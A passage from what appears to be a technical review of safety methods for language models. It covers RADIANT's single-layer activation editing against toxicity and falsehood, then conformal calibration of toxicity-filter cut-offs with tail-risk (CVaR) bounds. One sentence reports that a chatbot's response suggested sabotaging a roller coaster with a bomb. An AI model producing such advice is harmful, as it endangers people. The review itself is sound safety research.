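where θ is a list of weights and ϑ is a constant. It flags the text as undesirable if the score is zero or higher.

Training aims to minimise the false-alarm rate plus w times the miss rate. These rates are hard to minimise directly with gradient descent, because a small change in the weights usually changes no verdicts, which makes the gradient zero. Nguyen and colleagues therefore replace each verdict with the probability 1/(1 + exp(−score)). A harmless text with a score of 2 then counts as 0.88 of a false alarm, and one with a score of −2 as 0.12.

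Each layer then flags a text if at least τ of its heads flag it. Nguyen and colleagues choose τ to minimise misses and consider false alarms only to break ties, because they regard a miss as the worse error. They keep the layer with the best detector. On Llama-7B, the error rates were lowest around layers 11 to 14, while the best layer was 18 for Qwen2-7B and 25 for Mistral-7B.

If the chosen layer flags a text, RADIANT edits only the heads whose probes flagged it. ITI adds a fixed vector to selected heads across several layers, so probes in later layers receive inputs unlike their training data. RADIANT avoids this problem by editing only one layer.

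The choice of w strongly affects the probes. The next table gives average error rates for Llama-7B, where an undesirable text is a false answer to a question.

| w | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 32% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 11% |
| 2.0 | 76% | 5% |
| 2.5 | 78% | 0% |
| 3.0 | 97% | 0% |

Nguyen and colleagues recommend raising w until just before the probes start to flag everything, and they use 2.5 in most experiments. A probe that flags every text has a loss of 1 whatever w is, because it misses nothing and its false-alarm rate is 100%. A probe that misses 10% of undesirable texts does better only if its false-alarm rate is below 75% at w = 2.5, or below 70% at w = 3.

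However, the collapse at w = 3 is probably a failure of training. By the table's figures, the probes trained at w = 2.5 would have a loss of about 0.78 at w = 3, well below the 0.97 of the probes trained at w = 3. Once all scores are large and positive, the smoothed loss is almost flat, so gradient descent can get stuck there.

With false alarms at 78%, the detector is not very selective, and RADIANT probably edited most of the true answers in the truthfulness tests. Suppose the chosen layer has 32 heads with this average rate, and 11 votes are enough to flag a text, as in one of the paper's experiments. A true answer then gets about 25 votes on average. Unflagged answers get at most 10 votes and flagged answers at most 32, so the layer must flag at least 68% of the true answers to reach that average. The chosen layer may be better than average, however, and toxicity may be easier to detect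 than falsehood.

### The smallest sufficient correction

For each head, RADIANT summarises the flagged activations by their mean μ̂ and their covariance matrix, whose square root is Ŝ. It then looks for a new normal distribution, with mean μ and covariance S², that stays as close as possible to the old one and that the probe would accept with probability 1−γ:

minimise ‖μ − μ̂‖² + ‖S − Ŝ‖²

subject to θ · μ + ϑ + Γ‖Sθ‖ ≤ 0, with Γ = Φ⁻¹(1−γ).

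Here ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, ‖Sθ‖ is the length of the vector Sθ, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. For γ = 5%, Γ is 1.645.

If the new activations are normally distributed, the probe's scores are too, with mean θ · μ + ϑ and standard deviation ‖Sθ‖. The constraint requires the mean score to be at least Γ standard deviations below the boundary at zero, so at most a fraction γ of the scores fall above it. The problem is convex, and a standard solver takes about 50 seconds for each head.

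RADIANT turns the old distribution into the new one with a linear map, a ← Ga + g. It calculates G and g with MiMiC's formula, using μ and S² as the target mean and covariance. MiMiC moves activations to the distribution of harmless text, whereas RADIANT moves them to the nearest distribution that satisfies the probe.

With only one activation, one can solve the problem by hand. Suppose that flagged activations have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the probe flags values of 0 or more. RADIANT must choose a new mean m and standard deviation s that minimise

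(m − 1)² + (s − 1)² subject to m + Γs ≤ 0.

At Γ = 0.5, the solution is m = −0.2 and s = 0.4. For Γ ≥ 1, it is m = 0 and s = 0, so every activation takes the same value. At Γ = 1.645, this solution has an objective value of 1 + 1 = 2, while keeping the standard deviation at 1 would require a mean of −1.645 and give a value of 7.0. The smallest change that satisfies the probe's constraint therefore removes all the spread. In a real head, activations would collapse only along the probe's direction, but differences between texts along that direction would disappear.

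To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues require the new distribution to have at least as much spread as harmless text. If that spread is also 1 in the example, m must be −Γ.

| Problem solved | Nominal γ | New mean | New standard deviation | An activation of 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, Γ = 0.5 | 31% | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Plain, Γ = 1.645 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread at least 1, Γ = 1.645 | 5% | −1.645 | 1 | 0.355 |
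| Spread at least 1, Γ = 15 | 4 × 10⁻⁵¹ | −15 | 1 | −13 |

In the last two rows, the map is a constant shift of −2.645 and −16, respectively. Γ therefore works much like the strength setting in ITI, except that RADIANT measures the distance from the probe's boundary instead of from the original activation.

Nguyen and colleagues used Γ = 15 in most experiments. If harmless activations in the example had a mean of −1, MiMiC would move the flagged ones by 2 on average, while RADIANT would move them by 16, to a point 14 standard deviations beyond the harmless mean. RADIANT makes the smallest edit that meets its constraint, but at Γ = 15 that edit is very large.

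### How much the guarantee covers

The guarantee can fail in the plain problem because the spread can collapse to zero. Every edited activation then lies exactly on the boundary, where the probe's score is zero, and the probe's rule counts a score of zero as undesirable. A tiny additional shift would fix this. The minimum spread also avoids it, as long as the probe's scores for harmless text vary at all.

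The assumption of normality is a larger problem. RADIANT fits the normal distribution to activations that the probe has flagged, which all lie on one side of the boundary, but a normal distribution always has some probability on the other side. The nominal γ of 4 × 10⁻⁵¹ is also far too small to check with data. The whole truthfulness dataset has 5,918 question-answer pairs, and even Γ = 5, the lowest value the researchers tried, corresponds to a γ of about one in 3.5 million.

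A weaker guarantee holds without normality. The map gives the edited activations the intended mean and covariance whatever the shape of their distribution. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance that any random quantity lies Γ or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1+Γ²). At Γ = 15, this bound is 0.44%. At Γ = 1.645, it is 27%, compared with 5% under normality. Guaranteeing 5% without assuming normality requires a Γ of about 4.4. This argument assumes that the activations during generation have the same mean and covariance as the flagged training examples.

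Even a perfect guarantee would cover only the probe's classification of the activations, and the text can remain undesirable after that classification changes. On Llama-7B with w = 2.5 and Γ = 15, the probes detect almost all false answers, and the edit should reverse nearly all of those classifications. Yet only 44.5% of the edited model's answers were true, up from 22.2% before the edit. The probe's direction evidently has some influence on truthfulness, but much less than the guarantee might suggest.

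Nor does γ limit the tail of the harm score. It limits only how often an edited activation still looks undesirable to a probe.

### Results on toxicity

Nguyen and colleagues trained RADIANT to reduce toxicity, using comments from a Jigsaw competition, and ran the standard test on GPT-2 Large with harmless prompts. The rows below come from their comparison table. DAPT is additional training on non-toxic text, and diversity counts distinct word pairs.

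| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 | 0.85 |
| MiMiC, means only | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 | 0.85 |
| ITI | 0.31 | 0.12 | 33.1 | 0.85 |
| MiMiC, means and covariances | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 0.84 |
| RADIANT | 0.27 | 0.09 | 27.1 | 0.85 |
| DAPT | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.3 | 0.84 |
| Goodtriever | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27.1 | 0.82 |
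| DExperts | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.2 | 0.84 |

RADIANT has the lowest toxicity of the activation methods and raises perplexity the least. The full version of MiMiC has the same toxicity probability but increases perplexity by 6.0, compared with 2.4 for RADIANT. These results are good evidence for RADIANT's approach, although they do not separate the effect of the correction from the effect of the detector.

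DExperts, which reweights next tokens using two additional models, reduces toxicity probability by 92%, compared with 64% for RADIANT at the same perplexity. Goodtriever uses the DExperts formula but replaces the two models with a search through stored toxic and non-toxic comments. It also does clearly better than RADIANT.

RADIANT's advantage over these methods is speed. On GPT-2 Large, it increased the time per answer by 3.0%, or by 1.7% when the software edited the heads in parallel, which is possible because they are all in one layer. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, reports a tenfold latency overhead for DExperts, much more than in the TRACE study. But TRACE is nearly as fast as RADIANT and left much less toxicity at a similar perplexity. If TRACE's preparation time is acceptable, RADIANT's small speed advantage hardly justifies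 the extra toxicity.

Preparing RADIANT is quick. For Llama-7B, training the probes takes about 16 seconds per layer and computing the edits takes about 52 seconds per head. Training probes for all 32 layers and computing edits for the 32 heads of the chosen layer would take a little over half an hour.

The rows of the table come from different studies. The figures for unmodified GPT-2, DExperts and DAPT match those in *Goodtriever*, which confirms that the column shows the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. The replication study found that only 4.2% of all GPT-2's continuations of non-toxic prompts were toxic.

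Combining old and new rows is risky, because Pozzobon and colleagues found a drop nearly as large as RADIANT's whole improvement when they rescored UDDIA. But the TRACE study later reported almost the same figures for GPT-2 Large as this table. If those were new measurements, the scorer had changed little in the meantime, and most of RADIANT's improvement is real.

The comparison with ITI is probably the most reliable. Neither *Goodtriever* nor the MiMiC study reports results for ITI, so Nguyen and colleagues presumably ran both methods themselves. With 10,000 prompts, the difference between 0.12 and 0.09 would also be too large to be due to chance.

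### Which part of the method helps

The truthfulness tests show more about how RADIANT works. They use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 judge whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. An answer such as "I have no comment" can count as true without being informative, so Nguyen and colleagues also report the product of the two scores.

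Llama-7B alone has a product of 21.2%, and RADIANT raises it to 40.4%. The researchers then exchanged parts between RADIANT and ITI.

| Heads chosen by | Edit | Product |
|---|---|---|
| ITI | ITI | 26.5% |
| RADIANT | ITI | 26.9% |
| ITI | RADIANT | 36.7% |
| RADIANT | RADIANT | 40.4% |

Most of the gain over ITI therefore comes from the edit. RADIANT's choice of heads adds 3.7 points when used with its own edit, but almost nothing when used with ITI's. This gives some support for working in a single layer, though the benefit is modest.

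The training loss for the probes also matters. On Llama-7B, Nguyen and colleagues got a product of 30.4% with ordinary cross-entropy, which does not give misses extra weight, and 37.6% with a weighted cross-entropy that gives misses the same extra weight as RADIANT's loss. Reweighting a standard loss can therefore account for about seven of the ten points that separate RADIANT from ordinary cross-entropy on this model. On Llama3-8B, the weighted cross-entropy had a slightly higher product than RADIANT, 38.4% against 37.8%, although RADIANT gave more true answers.

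Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to how the two losses penalize confident errors. If a probe gives an undesirable text a 0.01 probability of being undesirable, the cross-entropy loss is 4.6 before weighting, and at 0.0001 it is 9.2. RADIANT's loss is 0.99 and 0.9999 in the same two cases. A probe trained with RADIANT's loss can therefore make very confident false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. The miss rate on Llama-7B was 2.3% with RADIANT's loss and 10.4% with weighted cross-entropy. On Llama3-8B, the rates were 5.4% and 12.8%.

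The next table shows how w and Γ affect Llama-7B. The last column is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after the edit.

| w | Γ | True | Informative | Product | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 22.2% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 0 |
| 1.0 | 15 | 26.0% | 94.0% | 24.4% | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 32.0% | 91.0% | 29.1% | 0.05 |
| 2.0 | 15 | 39.5% | 91.9% | 34.8% | 0.06 |
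| 2.5 | 15 | 44.5% | 90.8% | 40.4% | 0.07 |
| 3.0 | 15 | 38.9% | 87.9% | 34.2% | 0.13 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 28.4% | 92.0% | 26.1% | 0.01 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 36.1% | 91.5% | 33.0% | 0.04 |
| 2.5 | 20 | 43.5% | 84.2% | 36.6% | 0.18 |

Raising Γ from 5 to 15 increases the share of true answers from 28.4% to 44.5%, even though Γ = 5 already reverses nearly all the probe's classifications under the normal assumption. This suggests that the probe's classification does not by itself determine whether the answer is true. Beyond 15, informativeness drops sharply with no further gain in truthfulness. Γ therefore behaves like a strength setting, and Nguyen and colleagues tune it by trial.

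Raising w from 1 to 2.5 improves the product from 24.4% to 40.4%, even though the average false-alarm rate rises from 32% to 78%. False alarms may do little harm here because Llama-7B answers most of these questions falsely, so there are few true answers to damage. When the goal is to reduce toxicity, however, nearly all outputs are already harmless, and every false alarm changes one of them. A weight that works well on TruthfulQA could therefore be much too high for a chatbot.

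The best result in this table may also slightly overstate the method's performance. Nguyen and colleagues describe the scores for different values of w as validation results, but the figures for the chosen setting and the unedited model are identical to those in their main results. If both sets of figures come from the same questions, they chose the setting using the same data they used to evaluate it.

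### Other models and the loss of informativeness

RADIANT produced more true answers than ITI on every model in the next table. The informativeness figures are the product divided by the share of true answers.

| Model | True: unedited | True: ITI | True: RADIANT | Informative: unedited → RADIANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 22.2% | 28.0% | 44.5% | 95% → 91% |
| Llama3-8B | 44.2% | 46.9% | 50.8% | 74% → 74% |
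| Llama2-chat-13B | 59.9% | 63.0% | 74.2% | 87% → 86% |
| Gemma-2B | 51.2% | 54.7% | 59.6% | 61% → 60% |
| GPT-2 Large | 21.9% | 31.1% | 38.7% | 88% → 78% |

The gain on Llama-7B is unusually large. With 817 questions, each share of true answers has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, so chance could explain much of the 3.9-point lead over ITI on Llama3-8B. Putting 50 examples in the prompt, without editing activations, raised Llama-7B's score to 39.8%, close to RADIANT's result. Combining the examples with RADIANT raised it to 57.4%.

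On GPT-2 Large, retraining all the weights gave 38.3% true answers, about the same as RADIANT, but the retrained model's KL divergence was 0.46, compared with 0.12 for RADIANT. Its answers were more informative, so the product of its true and informative rates was higher, at 35.2% compared with 30.2% for RADIANT.

The loss of informativeness varies between models and is largest on GPT-2 Large, the model used in the toxicity test, with the possible exception of Qwen2-7B. For Qwen2-7B, the paper lists 53.1% true answers and 77.5% for the product of the true and informative shares. A product of two shares cannot exceed either of them, so the column headings are probably reversed. If so, RADIANT increased true answers from 64.1% to 77.5% but reduced informativeness from 79% to 68%, and the product rose by only 2.5 points.

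Some later methods lose little or no informativeness. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares several on Llama-3.2-1B, which gives 42.4% true and 94.8% informative answers without steering. Linear-AcT, the transport method that treats each activation separately, raised these to 45.4% and 97.7%. A-LQR gave 63.6% true and 91.2% informative answers. ActAdd, which adds a fixed vector, had the most extreme trade-off, with 62.4% true but only 53.8% informative answers. The comparison did not include RADIANT, and its results on the larger Llama models cannot be compared directly with these.

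Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether edits learned on TruthfulQA work on other data. The edits raised Llama-7B's share of true answers from 18.5% to 22.1% on NQOpen questions and from 92.3% to 96.5% on TriviaQA questions. They also raised precision (the share of stated facts that are true) in long factual descriptions by about one percentage point for both Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, but with only 120 descriptions for each model, this could be chance.

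Creative writing is useful for testing the damage from false alarms, because invented stories don't need to be truthful. Qwen2-7B scored 592.5 on a creative-writing benchmark that ranks models by Elo rating. Its rating fell to 578.6 with RADIANT and to 554.6 with ITI. Under the standard Elo formula, the RADIANT version would win 48% of comparisons with the unedited model, and the ITI version 45%. Nguyen and colleagues expected some decline, since an edit that favours truthful statements may restrict the choice of words.

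## Setting a threshold that keeps tail risk below a target

RADIANT's guarantee covers only how a probe classifies the activations. Calibration chooses a setting so that a limit holds for people's judgement of the text itself. A classifier's machine score takes very little compute but is often wrong. Human ratings are the reference, but nobody can collect one before every answer. The designer therefore collects human ratings once, for a calibration set of prompts and responses, and uses them to choose one cut-off on the machine score. The system then returns only responses that score below the cut-off.

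A cut-off that just meets the target on the calibration set may miss it on new prompts, because the calibration prompts may have been unusually mild by chance. Calibration methods add a safety margin to account for this. They differ in which risk measure they limit and how large a margin they need.

### Limiting the average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, solved the problem for the mean. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on prompt i when the cut-off is λ, and let B be the highest possible loss. For a toxicity filter, the method picks the highest λ that satisfies

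(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B is the largest loss the next prompt could have. With 999 calibration prompts, ratings from 0 to 1 and a target α of 0.05, the calibration losses may add up to at most 49. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000, so its expected loss is at most (49 + 1)/1,000, or 0.05. This bound doesn't depend on the accuracy of the language model or the classifier. Under mild conditions, the expected loss is also close to the target, at least α − 2B/(n+1), or 0.048 in this example.

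The same procedure can limit other errors, such as the false alarms of the filter that Einbinder and colleagues calibrated.

The method requires that a stricter cut-off never increase the loss on any prompt. Toxicity filters can easily break this requirement. Here are four invented responses to one prompt.

| Response | Machine score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 |
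| C | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Suppose the system returns the most helpful response that passes, and C is the most helpful, followed by B and then A. With a cut-off of 0.5, it returns C, which people rate 0.05. With a stricter cut-off of 0.2, it returns B, which people rate 0.30. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise like this, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. They therefore replace each loss with the highest loss at that cut-off or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps, showing that a monotone loss makes the algorithm stable and that stability gives the guarantee. Other stable algorithms can therefore have a similar guarantee without a monotone loss.

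The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the risk with a particular set can exceed the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on finding tumours in medical images, with 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 0.1. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the measured risk averaged 0.0987 with a standard deviation of 0.0114. If the results were roughly normal, about 45% of the splits exceeded the target. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which calibrates classifiers that block a model's actions, reports the same problem with 100 calibration examples and recommends at least 1,000.

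A designer calibrates only once, and a guarantee that holds on average over hypothetical repeated calibrations may not hold for that one. The methods that follow therefore add a failure probability δ and require that, with probability at least 1−δ, the calibration produces a cut-off whose true risk is at most α.

### From the average to the tail

The symmetry argument applies to the expected loss on one new prompt. CVaR, the average over the worst 1−β share of losses, needs a different argument because it depends on the whole distribution. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) computes an upper bound for every quantile of the loss at once. The mean, VaR and CVaR are all weighted averages of quantiles, so the same bounds yield an upper bound for each of them.

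The simplest such limits come from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With probability at least 1−δ, the share of sampled losses below any given value differs from the true share by at most

ε = √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

A conservative bound uses the observed quantile at u + ε in place of the quantile at position u. When u is above 1 − ε, there is no observed quantile at u + ε, so the bound uses the maximum score.

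With 6,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.0175. This error is small for a median, but CVaR at β = 0.9 averages only the top 10% of losses, and the bound assigns the maximum score to 0.0175/0.10, or 17.5%, of that tail. If the maximum is 1, the bound is at least 0.175 even if people rated every accepted response 0, so a target of 0.15 would be impossible to meet.

The DKW inequality is this conservative because it allows the same margin of error at every quantile, although errors in position are much smaller at extreme quantiles. With 95% probability, the largest of 6,000 losses lies above the 99.95th percentile of the true distribution. The Berk–Jones statistic uses the exact distribution of each ranked loss, so it gives much tighter limits in the tail. These limits are somewhat wider than the 99.95th percentile figure suggests, because they must hold for all 6,000 ranks at once. Snell and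 colleagues also propose a truncated version that ignores the lower ranks when only the tail matters.

In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) used these bounds to choose a language model's system prompt, an instruction the model receives before each user's message. They computed an upper bound on the chosen risk for each candidate prompt, discarded the prompts whose bound exceeded the target, and picked the most helpful of the rest.

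Their chatbot test compared 20 system prompts for Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, on 3,500 user queries. They required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses have a Detoxify score of at most 0.05, which is a limit on VaR at β = 0.925. The system prompt with the highest average helpfulness exceeded this limit on new queries. Its response at the 92.5th percentile of Detoxify scores suggested sabotaging a roller coaster with a bomb. The best system prompt that passed the test stayed within the limit and led the model to refuse the same request. Few people would have guessed which prompt was safer, because the wording differed only slightly. One told the chatbot to share wisdom and be friendly, and the other told it to spread positivity and be kind.

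A limit on VaR does not restrict how bad the worst 7.5% of responses can be. The choice is also coarse because the designer can only pick from the system prompts on the list.

### Conformal tail risk control

Chen and colleagues combined a tail measure with a cut-off on individual responses in their 2025 paper. Calibration has five steps.

1. For each calibration prompt, sample a set of candidate responses and collect a machine score and a human rating for each one.
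2. For a given cut-off λ, accept the candidates whose machine score is below λ.
3. Take the worst human rating among the accepted candidates as the loss for that prompt, or 0 if there are none.
4. Estimate the CVaR of these losses over all prompts and add a margin for chance.
5. Repeat for other cut-offs, from strict to loose, and keep the last one before the result exceeds the target α.

Setting the loss to the worst rating among the accepted candidates solves the problem in the four-response example. At cut-offs of 0.08, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.02, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.90, so loosening the cut-off never lowers it. The system may return any accepted candidate, such as the most helpful one, because none is rated worse than the loss used in calibration.

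Calibration makes the threshold cautious because it limits the chance that at least one accepted candidate is toxic, rather than the chance that the user sees a toxic response. If each of 32 accepted candidates has an independent 1% chance of being toxic, the user sees a toxic response 1% of the time, but at least one of the 32 is toxic 27.5% of the time.

The margin comes from the normal distribution. An estimate of CVaR from n prompts is a weighted average of ranked losses, which statisticians call an L-statistic, and for large n its error is approximately normal. The upper confidence bound is

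estimated CVaR + z × s/√n,

where z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. To find s, raise every loss below the estimated VaR to the VaR, take the standard deviation of the results, and divide it by 1−β.

In a hypothetical case with 1,000 prompts and β = 0.9, the estimated CVaR at some cut-off is 0.20 and the standard deviation after raising the low losses is 0.09. Then s is 0.9, the margin is 1.645 × 0.9/√1000 = 0.047, and the bound is 0.247, so the cut-off meets a target of 0.25. With 250 prompts, the margin would double and the cut-off would fail. It needs at least 877 prompts to pass.

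For comparison, the DKW bound for 1,000 prompts would count 43% of the tail at the maximum score, so it could not certify a target of 0.25 at any cut-off. (The main text of Chen and colleagues' paper prints the formula without √n, but their algorithm includes it. Without it, the bound in this case would be 1.68, higher than any possible rating.)

Chen and colleagues can test many cut-offs without correcting for the number of tests, because the true risk only rises as the cut-off loosens and so crosses the target at one particular cut-off. Their search stops at the first failure, so it can end beyond that point only if the bound was too low exactly there, which happens with a probability of about δ. Snell and colleagues test unordered candidates, where each extra test adds another chance of a false pass, so they divide δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, this would reduce δ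 from 0.05 to 0.0025.

### Results on Llama 2

Chen and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and sampled 40 responses to each from Llama 2 7B. They removed responses that were too similar to others or had a perplexity at or above the median of 2.61, and kept at most 32 per prompt. They calibrated on 6,000 prompts and tested on the other 4,000. Because of the perplexity cutoff, the test left out roughly the less predictable half of the model's text.

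The "human" ratings came from Detoxify because real human ratings would have cost too much. With up to 32 candidates for each of 6,000 prompts, calibration could require 192,000 ratings. For the machine scores, the researchers retrained Detoxify on only the most and least toxic comments in a Jigsaw dataset. They trained three scorers this way, using 15%, 30% and 70% of the comments, and the scorers' rank correlations with the original Detoxify were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78.

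The experiments used targets from 0.15 to 0.35 and tail levels β of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Meeting these targets requires substantial filtering. In the experimental data, discarding the highest 10% of losses lowered CVaR to about 0.36, and discarding the highest 20% lowered it to about 0.14.

All three methods of calculating the bound kept the measured CVaR below the target. The L-statistic method came closest to the target, so it rejected the fewest responses and needed the fewest samples. Its advantage over the DKW and Berk–Jones bounds grew as β rose, as expected, because those bounds are weakest in the extreme tail. A higher correlation between the two scorers also reduced the number of samples needed.

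These results confirm that the statistics work when one classifier stands in for people. They are weaker evidence of how strict the cut-off would need to be with real ratings. A retrained copy of Detoxify probably misses many of the same things as the original, while people might object to things that neither version detects. The guarantee would still hold with a poor scorer, but the cut-off would have to be stricter. Real ratings also tend to have only a few possible values, whereas the theorem assumes that losses vary continuously.

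### The cost of sampling until a response passes

In use, Chen and colleagues' system samples one response at a time and returns the first whose machine score is below the cut-off. If a fraction *a* of the base model's responses to a prompt would pass, this takes 1/*a* samples on average. The filter's KL divergence for that prompt is log(1/*a*), the logarithm of that average. A prompt that needs ten samples on average has a divergence of 2.3.

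The average number of samples needed per prompt depends heavily on the difficult prompts. Suppose 99 prompts have a pass rate of 90% and one has a pass rate of 1%. The average is (99/0.9 + 1/0.01)/100 = 2.1 samples, and the one difficult prompt accounts for nearly half of the total. If no response to a prompt can pass, the system will keep sampling forever unless it abstains.

A stricter target also costs more. Chen and colleagues show this only in graphs, but *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) reports numbers for a related method, which limits mean loss by sending difficult queries from a cheap model to a more expensive one. On TruthfulQA, tightening the target from 0.25 to 0.05 raised the share of queries sent to the expensive model from 27% to 78%, the cost per 1,000 questions from $0.18 to $0.51, and accuracy from 62% to 80%.

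The quality of the scorer matters just as much. Suppose that 5% of responses to every prompt have a human rating of 1 and the rest have a rating of 0. Calibration uses 32 candidates per prompt, and the target for CVaR at 0.9 is 0.25, so at most 2.5% of prompts may have a toxic candidate among those accepted. A perfect scorer rejects only the toxic 5%, and the system needs 1.05 samples per answer on average. Ignoring the margin for chance, a scorer that gives random numbers can also meet the target, but only with a cut-off that 1.6% of responses pass, which raises the average to 63 samples per answer.

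This example also shows that Chen and colleagues' sampling rule can fall outside their theorem, which covers responses chosen from a candidate set like those used in calibration. With the random scorer, all 32 candidates fail for 60% of prompts, and calibration assigns each of these prompts a loss of 0. A system that keeps sampling beyond 32 eventually answers every prompt. Because the scores are random, 5% of those answers are toxic, and CVaR is 0.50, twice the target. To keep the guarantee, the system must stop after as many candidates as calibration used, apply the same perplexity and similarity rules, and abstain if no candidate passes.

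Calibration cannot make up for a poor scorer because, as *ConformalGuard* notes, it does not change how the scorer ranks responses. Language models used as scorers also tend to produce ties because they use only a few values, as *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) reports. No cut-off can separate tied responses, so a strict target may force the system to reject a large group of them together. With GPT-4o as the scorer and a false-alarm target of 1%, the classifier in *ConformalGuard* caught 56% of the cases it should have caught. Breaking ties at random raised this to 80%, but chance then affected 17% of its decisions.

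### Small calibration sets

Chen and colleagues' theorem guarantees a success rate of 1−δ only as the number of calibration prompts approaches infinity, although they describe their method as giving guarantees for finite samples. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested the method with 200 calibration examples, β = 0.8 and δ = 0.1. On two image tasks and one text emotion-labelling task, it kept the measured CVaR below the target in about 84% of trials, rather than the nominal 90%.

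Part of this shortfall comes from how Shi and colleagues measured success. They measured CVaR on 500 test examples, which adds chance variation, whereas Chen and colleagues' guarantee applies to the true CVaR. If all errors were exactly normal, the method would pass this test in only about 86% of trials, even if the guarantee held perfectly for the true CVaR. The remaining shortfall of two percentage points is better evidence of a problem with small samples.

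Their alternative requires no normal approximation. The ranked calibration losses divide the scale into bins, and each of the next m losses will fall into one of them. If all the losses come from the same source, every possible set of bin counts is equally likely. For example, with one calibration loss and two future ones, zero, one or two of the future losses will be lower, each with probability one third. The method draws many random sets of counts, places each future loss at the top of its bin, and calculates the CVaR for each set. The upper bound is the value that the CVaR exceeds in only a share δ of the draws.

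This bound held in 92.5% to 95.9% of trials. With a target of 0.4, the measured CVaR was on average 0.08 to 0.14 away from the target, compared with 0.32 to 0.34 for the Berk–Jones bound. The method is therefore much less conservative than the older bounds and still provides a guarantee for small samples. Shi and colleagues did not test it on toxic text, but the mathematics is not specific to images or emotions.

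### Adjusting the cut-off during use

A fixed cut-off relies on future prompts resembling the calibration prompts. Chen and colleagues (2026) replace it with a cut-off that changes after every output. Their method uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which turns CVaR into an ordinary average once the threshold q is known.

In round k, the system filters responses with the current cut-off λₖ and then learns the loss Lₖ, the worst human rating among the responses it accepted. It calculates

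ℓₖ = qₖ + (Lₖ − qₖ)₊ / (1−β)

and moves the cut-off:

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ − γ(ℓₖ − α),

where γ is a fixed step size. If ℓₖ is above the target, the filter becomes stricter, and if it is below, the filter becomes looser.

A second update learns q. The new value is the q between 0 and 1 that minimises

Σ [ q + (Lⱼ − q)₊ / (1−β) ] + (q − ½)² / (2ηₖ),

where the sum runs over all rounds so far. The sum alone would give the VaR of the past losses. The last term keeps q near the middle of the scale at first, when there is little data, and the method sets ηₖ automatically so that this term matters less and less.

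Suppose β = 0.85, α = 0.1, γ = 0.05, and q has settled at 0.05. After a harmless response with a loss of 0.02, ℓ is 0.05 and the cut-off rises by 0.0025. After a response with a loss of 0.9, ℓ is 0.05 + 0.85/0.15 = 5.72 and the cut-off falls by 0.28. One very toxic response therefore cancels the effect of about 112 harmless ones. A cut-off of 0.2 would fall to −0.08, and the system would reject everything for about the next 32 rounds. A user who arrives just after someone else has received a toxic answer may get no answer.

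Chen and colleagues prove that the CVaR of the first T losses is at most α + C/√T, even if an adversary chooses the prompts after seeing the cut-off. The constant C can be large. With the settings above and an initial cut-off of 0.5, their bounds give a CVaR of at most 0.26 after 10,000 outputs and 0.115 after a million. They also prove that no method can learn q with a worst-case total error that grows more slowly than √T, so a better update could reduce C but not improve the rate.

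In practice the method converged much faster. The researchers tested it on Llama 3.2-3B's responses to RealToxicityPrompts, with a target of 0.1 and β = 0.85, and again used Detoxify in place of human raters. The mix of responses stayed the same in one setting, shifted increasingly toward responses with the highest machine scores in the second, and combined that shift with sudden jumps in the third. After discarding the first 100 rounds, the researchers found that the method brought CVaR close to 0.1 in all three settings, though it fluctuated more in the two where the mix changed.

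For comparison, they used their 2025 method to choose a fixed cut-off from the first 1,000 samples. This cut-off kept CVaR well below the target in every setting, even the one without drift, so drift cannot explain why it was too strict. A more likely reason is that the fixed method calibrates on the worst of many candidates and then adds a margin, while the online method keeps adjusting until the measured risk reaches the target. The toxicity test therefore shows that a fixed cut-off can reject many acceptable responses, but not that drift makes it dangerous. The paper's other test, on investment portfolios, gives some evidence of that danger, because the tail risk of a fixed allocation rose sharply during the 2008 financial crisis while the online method stayed near its target.

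### What the guarantees assume

The fixed cut-off's guarantee holds only for prompts drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set. Zollo and colleagues calculated an upper bound on a chatbot's median toxicity from ordinary queries, then applied it to queries that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The measured median was 0.00083, above the bound of 0.00078.

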